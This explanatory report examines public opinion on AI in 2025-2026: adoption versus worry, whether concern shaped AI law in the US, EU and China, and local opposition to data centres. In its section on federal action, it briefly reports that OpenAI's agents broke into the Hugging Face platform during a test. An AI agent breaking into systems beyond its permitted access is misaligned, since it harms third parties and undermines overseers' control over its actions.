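Japan's general fondness for machines hasn't led to heavy use of generative AI, and neither has its shortage of workers. Only 24.7% of working-age people in Japan used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 40.6% in South Korea, 凤凰网 reports. Japan ranked 48th in the world in the first quarter. An employer can put a robot on an assembly line without anyone changing their habits, but a chatbot saves work only if employees choose to use it or their managers insist.

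The share of people in Japan who use AI rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft links the growth to models that work better in Japanese. On a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, an OpenAI model from 2023 scored about 50% in Japanese, 20 points below its English score. A 2024 model scored about 80%, 9 points below its English score. Government policies also changed over the same period, so better Japanese may not fully explain the growth. But people have a good reason not to use a tool that answers badly in their own language, however they feel about AI.

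### Use and worry over time

Following one country over time avoids some of the problems of comparing countries such as Denmark and Romania, because a country's language and institutions stay much the same.

Americans have used AI more while remaining worried about it. *How Americans are using AI at work* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 workers, in which nearly half used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 21% in 2023. Microsoft estimates that American use rose from 26.3% in the first half of 2025 to 33.0% a year later. The share of Americans who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI has stayed at about half since 2023.

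Worry may still have slowed the growth in use among Americans, but no survey can measure by how much. These trends only rule out the strong claim that a worried public won't adopt AI.

Lucau and colleagues report that Danes' private use of generative AI rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, while an index of their trust in AI stayed low, at 0.41. But in another Danish survey, the share of people with a positive overall attitude to AI rose from 37% to 46% between 2024 and 2026. People may come to like a tool without trusting its output more.

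In Switzerland, acceptance of AI in decisions that affect people's lives fell as generative AI spread. Joachim Baumann and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people before ChatGPT's launch and a similar number afterwards. The share who found such use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. People can object to AI making these decisions, such as rejecting a loan application, and still use a chatbot to help them write.

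Familiarity had mixed effects even before ChatGPT. Michael Horowitz and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2018 and 2020 about AI in cars, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of every use except weapons. But people were less supportive when AI would affect their own lives directly, especially if it would take over a task they already did.

### Why worried people still use AI

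Much of the worry about AI is about what it will do to society. Lau and Nugroho report that a British participant in Gallup's test interviews was "not so worried for myself" but worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. One person can't prevent such effects by avoiding AI. A translator who fears for her profession won't save it by refusing to use AI, but she may lose clients to translators who work faster with it. Fear of falling behind may even lead her to learn to use it.

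Employers also make some of the decisions about AI use, and surveys rarely separate people who chose to use it from people whose employer chose it for them.

Other people use AI without noticing, so they can't easily refuse it. Companies build it into search engines and home devices, but participants in Gallup's interviews mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots. People who say they avoid AI may therefore use a good deal of it.

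Stated worry seems to matter most when people can easily do without AI. Daily Sabah reports that when Gallup surveyed American workers who had AI tools available but didn't use them, the most common reason, given by 46%, was that they preferred to keep working as they did now. About four in ten cited ethical objections, privacy concerns or doubts that AI would help. So disapproval keeps some people from using AI, but habit is at least as common a reason, and workers can change their habits without changing their opinion of AI.

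Doubts about quality can also put people off. Daily Sabah describes a lawyer who tried AI for legal research and found that AI tools, even those designed for legal work, made things up. In Singapore, a 27-year-old executive assistant told AsiaOne (*Young adults under 35 report lowest AI adoption*, 2026) that she could use AI for emails and routine tasks but chose not to, because checking and correcting its text often took too long. AsiaOne's survey found that Singaporeans under 35 used AI less than older people and were more likely to think its impact was negative. Elsewhere, young people usually use AI most. In Denmark, for example, 77.6% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with 14.8% of those aged 65 to 74.

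People's comfort with AI also depends on the task. In a Danish survey that Lucau and colleagues cite, 40% of people were comfortable with AI recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15% in law and public casework. People who avoid chatbots at home can still be subject to AI in public casework.

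## Does public concern turn into AI law?

Most people in the countries pollsters have studied want governments to regulate AI, but their wishes rarely explain which laws pass or when. In 2025 and 2026, public opinion probably did more to stop attempts to weaken oversight than to create new rules. Security scares, lobbying and competition between the United States and China better explain the timing of most new measures.

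### What people ask for

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In all seven countries, the average respondent agreed that AI requires regulation. This may overstate support for regulation, because respondents gave up nothing by agreeing and some people agree with almost any statement.

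Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals whose features varied at random. One proposal might promote innovation through rules that companies write for themselves, and the other might protect safety through an agreement between governments. The random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

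Safety had the largest effect. Respondents chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. If each proposal's aim was an independent coin toss, half of the pairs had matching aims, and safety proposals in those pairs won half the time by definition:

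*0.56 = ½ × 0.50 + ½ × share choosing safety when the aims differ*

The missing share is 0.62. Most people preferred safety when they had to choose, but innovation still won almost four in ten direct contests.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in India and China. It was statistically significant in every country except China. Respondents also preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so international rules had the least support in the two countries that lead in AI.

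Many Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Only 8% in that poll thought development was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast (76% against 54%), but about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

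### What the questions leave out

None of these questions about speed mentions the downsides of a slowdown. AP-NORC also let people call every goal important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most people gave high importance to protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, as well as keeping AI under control. These answers are little help to a minister who has to trade one goal for another.

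Some pollsters do mention a downside of safety rules, and people usually still support safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which suggests that adequate ones already exist, and it did not say which rules it meant. Slower development is also abstract, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a specific consequence, such as a medicine arriving two years late.

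The downside of AI regulation that American politicians mention most is falling behind China. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

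Fewer Americans support international cooperation on AI if the United States has to cede control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that in a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, this condition reduced support from 47% to 34%, a net loss of more than a quarter of the supporters. An international agreement to slow AI would probably require the United States to cede control.

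People also disagree about who should regulate. Voters in the Fox News poll split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of respondents supported giving the federal government the power to block a risky AI system. Yet according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. So at least some people want to give the government a power they don't trust it to use well. A bill that names a regulator can therefore lose the majority that supports regulation in general.

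### Do governments do what the public wants?

Political scientists disagree about how much influence ordinary citizens have. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. After they accounted for the views of affluent citizens and interest groups, average citizens had almost no separate influence. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. At that rate, a new AI rule with 80% support would be more likely to fail than to pass.

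Critics reply that rich people and everyone else usually want the same things. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), a review of 1,163 estimates from 25 studies, describes Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's reanalysis of Gilens's data. They found that the affluent and the middle class took opposite sides on only about one proposal in ten, and that the affluent won 53% of those disputes.

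When two groups hold such similar views, it is hard to tell statistically which of them a government is following. Richer people also tend to know more about politics and answer surveys more consistently, which makes their views easier to measure. A model may therefore attribute a policy that both groups wanted to the influence of the rich. Gilens answers that a citizen who gets the policies she wants only because rich people happen to agree with her has no real influence, and will lose when they stop agreeing. The studies in the review tend to find that the rich have more influence, but the estimated size of their advantage depends heavily on the statistical method.

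The rich and everyone else seem to broadly agree on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high levels of education and senior jobs also preferred safety to innovation, though less strongly. A government that listened only to them would still regulate AI, but it might give up safety requirements more easily when companies objected.

Companies and campaign groups probably influence AI law more than rich voters do. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) describes research on histories of American policy. These histories mention interest groups nearly as often as they mention legislators and officials, but seldom credit public opinion directly. Historians may overlook public opinion, however, because voters' worries don't leave records the way lobbyists' meetings do.

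### When voters pay attention

Business has less influence over rules that voters care about. This is the main finding of *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), a study of company takeover rules in Europe and Japan. When few people follow an issue, politicians rely on companies for expertise and face no political penalty for pleasing them. As more people follow it, ignoring voters becomes riskier. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) judged that lobbying still worked well on issues that drew little public attention.

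United businesses don't always win either. In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith (2000) argues that legislators become more responsive to their constituents when companies take a united position. The issues that unite companies also tend to be ones the public notices. Smith thinks business gains most when it works with think tanks to change what people believe the government should do.

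A scandal can quickly make an issue matter more to the public. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that scandals turn vague discontent into visible anger and give reformers a brief opening. Their research includes nearly 70,000 survey respondents. In their experiments, people who read real news stories about corporate scandals became more supportive of regulating companies, and adding stories about individual victims made little difference.

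In 2010, a Senate committee published emails in which Goldman Sachs staff disparaged an investment that the bank was selling to its clients. Republican senators had been blocking a financial reform bill, but they gave up within days because none of them wanted to defend the bank on television. Congress loosened the resulting law in 2018, when fewer people were paying attention. The change exempted some banks from certain requirements, including Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023.

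Demand for regulation may also fall once rules arrive. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat that stops calling for heat once the room is warm:

*demand for more policy = preferred level of policy − actual level of policy*

Suppose voters want AI rules at level 8 on a scale of 10 and the current rules are at level 3, so their demand for more is 5. If the government raises the rules to level 6, demand falls to 2, even though voters still want level 8. Wlezien tested this idea on American spending on defence and five social programmes, and found that when Congress spent more on a programme, fewer people wanted further increases.

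In the thermostat model, public demand for regulation can adjust to policy only if people know what the policy is. Governments publish budget figures every year, but few voters could say how strict AI rules are. A well-publicised announcement might therefore reduce that demand even if it changed little inside the companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same core questions twice in 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the second round ended in July, too early to show any reaction to the federal government's September agreement with AI companies.

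AI may not follow this pattern. According to *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, opinion on non-partisan issues does not react when the governing party changes, because voters expect much the same policy from either party. AI still looks non-partisan in one respect. Labow reports that 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A voter who is angry about AI but sees no difference between the parties has little reason to switch parties.

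### The fight over American state laws

The clearest victory for the public's side was blocking a proposed federal limit on state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part of the bill.

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Senators had been negotiating a shorter ban, and when the talks collapsed, even supporters of the ban voted to remove it. Public opinion was also only one source of pressure. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who had their own powers to protect, objected to the ban, and child-safety groups and musicians campaigned against it. Most voters had probably never heard of the ban, so public opinion most likely mattered through these organised groups, who could tell senators that a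 vote for it would be hard to defend. This fits Smith's argument, since much of the AI industry wanted a single national rulebook and lost.

Congress left a similar ban on state AI laws out of its annual defence bill in December 2025, but days later President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that only 16% of them, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but the poll's wording alone is unlikely to explain support this low.

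California shows how industry can narrow a popular idea without blocking it. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions before release and made them liable for some disasters. A year later, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. Both laws mostly require disclosure, and a company that complies can release a model on the day it planned.

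### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a campaign fund, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action (unrelated to the British pollster Public First), which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

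Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's AI safety law, as an early target. But its advertisements attacked him for his past work for Palantir, which supplies software to immigration agents. This suggests that the industry's strategists thought regulation was popular, since they would have had less reason to avoid the subject of AI if they had expected voters to share their views.

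Spending on political advertising can still weaken the link between public opinion and law. A legislator who sees a colleague attacked with millions of dollars of ads may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and voters won't know she considered one. Public concern gives her some protection, but only if it affects how people vote.

The Democrats' victory in the midterms is weak evidence of what voters think about AI, since voters had little preference between the parties on the issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in several major races. Disputes over data centres involve electricity bills and land as well as AI, and residents can win them without any change in federal law.

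### Bans, early access and outside auditors

The proposal closest to what people tell pollsters about the speed of AI development has not become law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and pause the development of advanced AI. Its failure alone is weak evidence that politicians ignore the public, because most bills in Congress fail and people who think AI is moving too fast might still oppose a ban. In November, Casar called for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to the magazine Reason.

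The federal government did act in June 2026, after a security scare. Two months earlier, as the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) notes, Anthropic had restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at hacking. Trump's order in June called for a voluntary system that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order ruled out licences.

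Public opinion can't easily explain why the administration changed course in June rather than earlier. About two-thirds of Americans already thought AI was moving too quickly in February, when the administration still opposed most new rules, and the share was about the same in September. Public concern may have made the change safer for Trump, but Mythos gave officials a specific reason to act. The administration has also refused to release information about how the system works, so voters can hardly judge whether they want more of it.

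On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

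There is a stronger case that public opinion mattered here. The accord came five weeks before the midterms, and independent checks are among the most popular ideas in the polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 86% support for independent safety standards. But the case for outside checks had also grown stronger in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Ortutay and Sanders report that by September, leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Companies may also have preferred promises to a law that a court could enforce. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought industry-drafted rules mainly served the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protected the public.

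Rivalry with China discourages AI regulation. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because China might gain an advantage, and 67% of Americans disapprove of how he is handling AI. If public opinion controlled policy, a president with that rating would probably have moved further toward the public's position.

### Europe and China

The European Union passed the world's most extensive AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. Its main requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

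Voters had not demanded a delay. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, surveyed people in several countries in April 2025 and found that they did not want governments to weaken AI rules. It also counted only six mentions of citizens in the EU's strategy for becoming a leader in AI, all about teaching them to use AI. But in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 large European firms asked for a two-year pause in the law. The Commission also worried about falling behind the United States and China, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. Pressure from industry and competition with other countries are therefore more likely causes of the delay than public opinion.

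Postponing the law gives the companies that sell and use AI screening software more time to meet the safety requirements. It doesn't slow AI, because employers can still buy the same software on the same date. Testers would benefit from a delay to the software itself.

In China, people can't vote out the government, but officials monitor complaints online and often respond when anger spreads. In 2020, a magazine article described how delivery apps set such short deadlines that couriers broke traffic laws to meet them. The article caused an outcry, and the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022 required companies to protect couriers. This resembles the scandals that Culpepper and Lee describe, except that the Chinese state can also censor a scandal before it spreads.

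China's rules for chatbots have more to do with political control than with public concern. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public, and the assessment covers forbidden political content as well as other risks. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August, after officials had approved it. Baidu may have needed some of those five months anyway. Support for regulation in China was among the highest in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. That support may partly reflect existing policy, because people may come to see strict rules as normal, and some may hesitate to criticise the state in a survey.

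### Time, conditions or neither

For each measure, the table gives the most likely main cause and the effect on deployment. The choice of main cause is a judgement, since several pressures usually acted at once.

| Measure | Likeliest main cause | Time before wide use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote to keep state AI laws | State officials and campaign groups, with public support | None | Existing ones survived |
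| California and New York safety laws | Campaigners and legislators, with industry narrowing the terms | None | Mostly disclosure |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Public concern and campaigners | None, as it is not law | None |
| June 2026 executive order | Security scare | Up to 30 days | Government access, officially voluntary |
| September 2026 accord | Security incident and company consent, perhaps with public pressure | None | Safety teams and auditors, voluntary |
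| Postponement of EU rules | Industry and rivalry | None | Later |
| Chinese chatbot registration | Political control | Varies, perhaps months | Binding assessment |

Public opinion seems to influence AI law, but only weakly. Its influence is strongest when politicians must defend an unpopular vote in public, as in the Senate in 2025, and weakest when officials and companies settle the details with little public attention. Public support also lets a government act quickly after an incident, because it doesn't have to persuade voters first. If Americans had been as relaxed about AI as they are about most software, the break-in at Hugging Face might have led only to an apology.

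Outside China, these measures mostly set conditions, many of them voluntary. Even the 30 days of early access in the United States may not lengthen testing. If a company gives officials access during a month it had already set aside for its own tests, the model still comes out on the planned date.

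## Has opposition to data centres slowed AI?

Local opposition has held up more AI construction than national law has. By one count, it blocked or delayed American data centre projects worth almost $200 billion in the first half of 2026. But developers had planned far more projects than they could build, so they probably lost little computing power to the opposition that year. The effect on later years could be larger. Most opponents object to electricity bills, water use and noise, and none of the limits that voters approved in November 2026 concerned AI safety.

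### Why residents can stop a data centre but not a chatbot

Developers train an AI model by running thousands of chips together, often for months, and they need more chips to answer users once the model is public. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. The largest planned sites need more than a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), and one megawatt is enough for several hundred American homes.

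A company can release a chatbot everywhere at once without local approval, but to build a data centre it needs land with the right zoning, a grid connection, water and often a tax break. A council, utility or state agency can refuse each of these. In November 2026, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected the rezoning of four areas of residential land for industry, a change that would have allowed data centres there, as Bonatesta reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

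### What the counts measure

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes the most quoted count. Its *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. The next update counted fewer projects, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The table also includes two earlier figures, from Fortune (2026) and Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*.

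| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Planned value |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Dozens | $152 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The public summary for early 2026 doesn't define "blocked" or "delayed", and Data Center Watch sells the project-level data separately. On an ordinary reading, a blocked project is one that officials refused or the developer gave up, while a delayed one may still go ahead. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covers an earlier two-year period. It counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, so delayed projects made up 72% of the total.

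The dollar values are planned investment, so a $2 billion project delayed by three months seems to add as much to the total as one that its developer abandons. A few very large proposals can also dominate the total. The 20 projects counted in spring 2025 had an average value of $4.9 billion, compared with $1.7 billion for the 75 projects counted in early 2026. Adding quarterly totals together may count a long dispute twice.

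TechSpot reports that more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter of 2026 were disrupted in that quarter. Data Center Watch studies opposition, so it may be more likely to notice contested projects, and its figure can't be assumed to hold for all American data centres.

Data Center Watch's list of opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, but only to 843 in the second, according to Fortune (2026). Opposition is also spreading abroad. DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* describes a campaign that followed the American midterms.

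Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives a total of $271 million since 2024, but this must mean $271 billion, because that quarter alone came to $64 billion.

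### Moratoriums

A moratorium can stop every new project in a place. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, as Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Some of these governments had not received a proposal. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached its neighbours. Superior, Wisconsin, paused construction for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

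Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on large data centres. The bill would have paused projects above 20 MW while officials studied their effects, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April because it would have stopped a data centre planned for a town that had lost its mill.

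New York went further in June, when its legislature passed a one-year data centre moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill needed more work, and on 14 July she instead signed an executive order pausing state environmental permits for new or expanded data centres of 50 MW or more. The order doesn't cover local permits or projects whose state applications were already complete, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but according to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), it has no fixed end date. It runs until a state agency finishes an environmental study.

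The order could affect a lot of planned construction. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values it at $10 billion, and Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* reports that developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to the state's grid. But ABC News notes that New York had not attracted the biggest data centres, and many grid requests never lead to a building.

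The pauses in Texas and Virginia may matter more, because developers want to build much more there. In summer 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause in grid connections and an audit, Data Center Watch reports. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In September, its board voted to pause new applications, according to DCD. A Virginia state senator then proposed a three-year statewide moratorium.

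Long and Webb reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026) that AI advocates feared in July that New York's decision would encourage Democrats elsewhere. Aton found that governors were hesitant to follow New York. After the midterms, Stock and Thornton reported in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (2026) that about 40% of the country's planned capacity was in states that wanted a pause. As Maine shows, a state that wants a pause may still not pass one.

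### The November votes and the developers' response

On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Bonatesta's list includes five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. All three moratoriums were in Maine, where the statewide pause had failed. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

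These results are weak evidence about the country as a whole, because such votes tend to take place where people are already fighting over data centres. Nine of the 40 results were also non-binding. Still, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) calls this the largest wave of such votes on record. The disputes have also led to recall elections, in which voters can remove officials before their terms end. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) describes anger that crossed party lines. But before the midterms, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

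State politicians have become less eager to attract data centres. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 11% of recent bills on data centres would create or increase incentives for them, down from 32% in an earlier set. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group.

Developers have started to sue over local refusals, with some early success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, explain that developers also increasingly withdraw before a vote, so that opponents in other counties have no refusal to cite. The developers may then choose a friendlier place or submit a changed design. Companies also invest in the places where they build. Microsoft, for example, put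 $31 million into a water recycling plant in Quincy and leased it back to the city for $10 a year.

### Power, equipment and money

Many data centres would open late even if nobody opposed them. In February 2026, the data company Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity due that year might be late, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition among the causes, so the estimate doesn't show how much delay opponents caused.

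Sightline also found that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so even an unopposed project that broke ground in March 2026 would normally open in 2027 at the earliest.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think even the 30% to 50% estimate is far too high. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites through official filings and satellite images. Over six months, its forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for space that other firms build and rent out changed by less than 5%. They argue that Sightline relies too much on announcements by inexperienced developers, many of whom have no financing, grid agreement or equipment orders. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it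 has an interest in this argument, but it also reports delays that are bad news for its clients' investments.

Several causes combined in one of those delays. In New Mexico, Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned to power a large data centre campus with gas turbines. State regulators questioned whether the turbines could stay below a pollution threshold, then ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but these also need gas. The state refused to let the planned pipeline cross public land, and federal regulators opened a full review of it. In June, Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029.

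Organised opponents slowed every step of this project. But the campus also needed an unbuilt pipeline and turbines that the developers hadn't yet secured. Without the opposition, it might have opened sooner, though probably not on its original date.

### Does a blocked project reduce computing power?

To estimate how much capacity AI companies lose to opposition, a researcher would need three numbers:

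*capacity lost = capacity blocked × share that developers would have built × share they don't replace elsewhere*

Suppose residents block 1,000 MW of proposed data centres, but developers would have built only 300 MW of it. If they build half of that in other counties instead, the net loss is 150 MW, or 15% of the headline figure.

Even without opposition, developers might have built only a small share of the data centres they proposed. By April 2026, they and other large electricity users had asked for more than 410 GW from the main Texas grid, nearly five times its record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of this as demand from data centres that will never exist. They also say that Maine had less than 5 MW of data centres planned. They must have considered the project in the former mill town too speculative to count, since the bill could have blocked it only if it was larger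 than 20 MW.

There is even less evidence on the share of blocked projects that developers replace elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that projects usually move when local politics go badly, but they don't count how many do. Relae's five withdrawals might be lost data centres or projects that will reappear in other counties. Following every blocked project for several years could show how many move, although some moves would be hard to spot because developers often use shell companies and change their designs.

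Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures that *Fortune* published in October. If the $64 billion that Relae counted would have been spent evenly over four years, the loss is $16 billion a year, or about 2% of that total. But if opponents stopped another $64 billion every quarter, the loss would grow to $256 billion a year after four years, about a third of the four companies' 2026 plans. This is a worst case, because it assumes that developers would otherwise have built every project and that they replaced none of them.

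The argument that opposition only moves data centres rather than slows AI is strongest for 2026. The largest companies hold land in many places, so they can often build on another site. Electrical equipment is also scarce, and several major manufacturers have orders for the next three or four years. If a blocked project gives up its place in the queue, the next buyer gets a transformer sooner. As long as equipment is scarcer than land, blocking a project hardly changes total capacity.

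But the evidence for this mostly comes from before the pauses in New York, Texas and Loudoun County, and it can't rule out a later shortage. A data centre can take more than four years to open after the land is bought, so many of the projects that residents blocked in 2026 would not have opened until the end of the decade. We would therefore expect a stable forecast for 2026 whether or not blocking them causes a shortage later.

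Developers also find it harder to move their projects as more places refuse them. The first developers to be turned away can try the next county, but later ones may find that it has adopted a moratorium too, as Superior did after Google's proposal in Hermantown. If suitable sites ever become scarcer than transformers, each new ban will reduce the total capacity that gets built. Opposition has probably not slowed AI much so far, but it could by about 2028 if restrictions keep spreading in the states where companies most want to build.

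### What residents ask for

Data Center Watch's first report found that opponents mostly worried about local problems, such as higher utility bills, water consumption, noise, property values and the loss of green space. The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects* adds the loss of farmland. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned about for years.

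Some opponents of data centres object to AI itself. Bernard thinks awareness of data centres' local harms merged with a broader backlash against AI, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) includes the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may be able to vote on the data centre where a company's next model would run, even though they have no vote on whether the company releases it.

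Residents often get some or all of what they ask for. In New Mexico, Oracle's fuel cells should emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 93% less than the roughly 499 tons its original plan would have allowed. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, won the right to approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Perry, Ohio, developers of the largest data centres must now give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax incentives.

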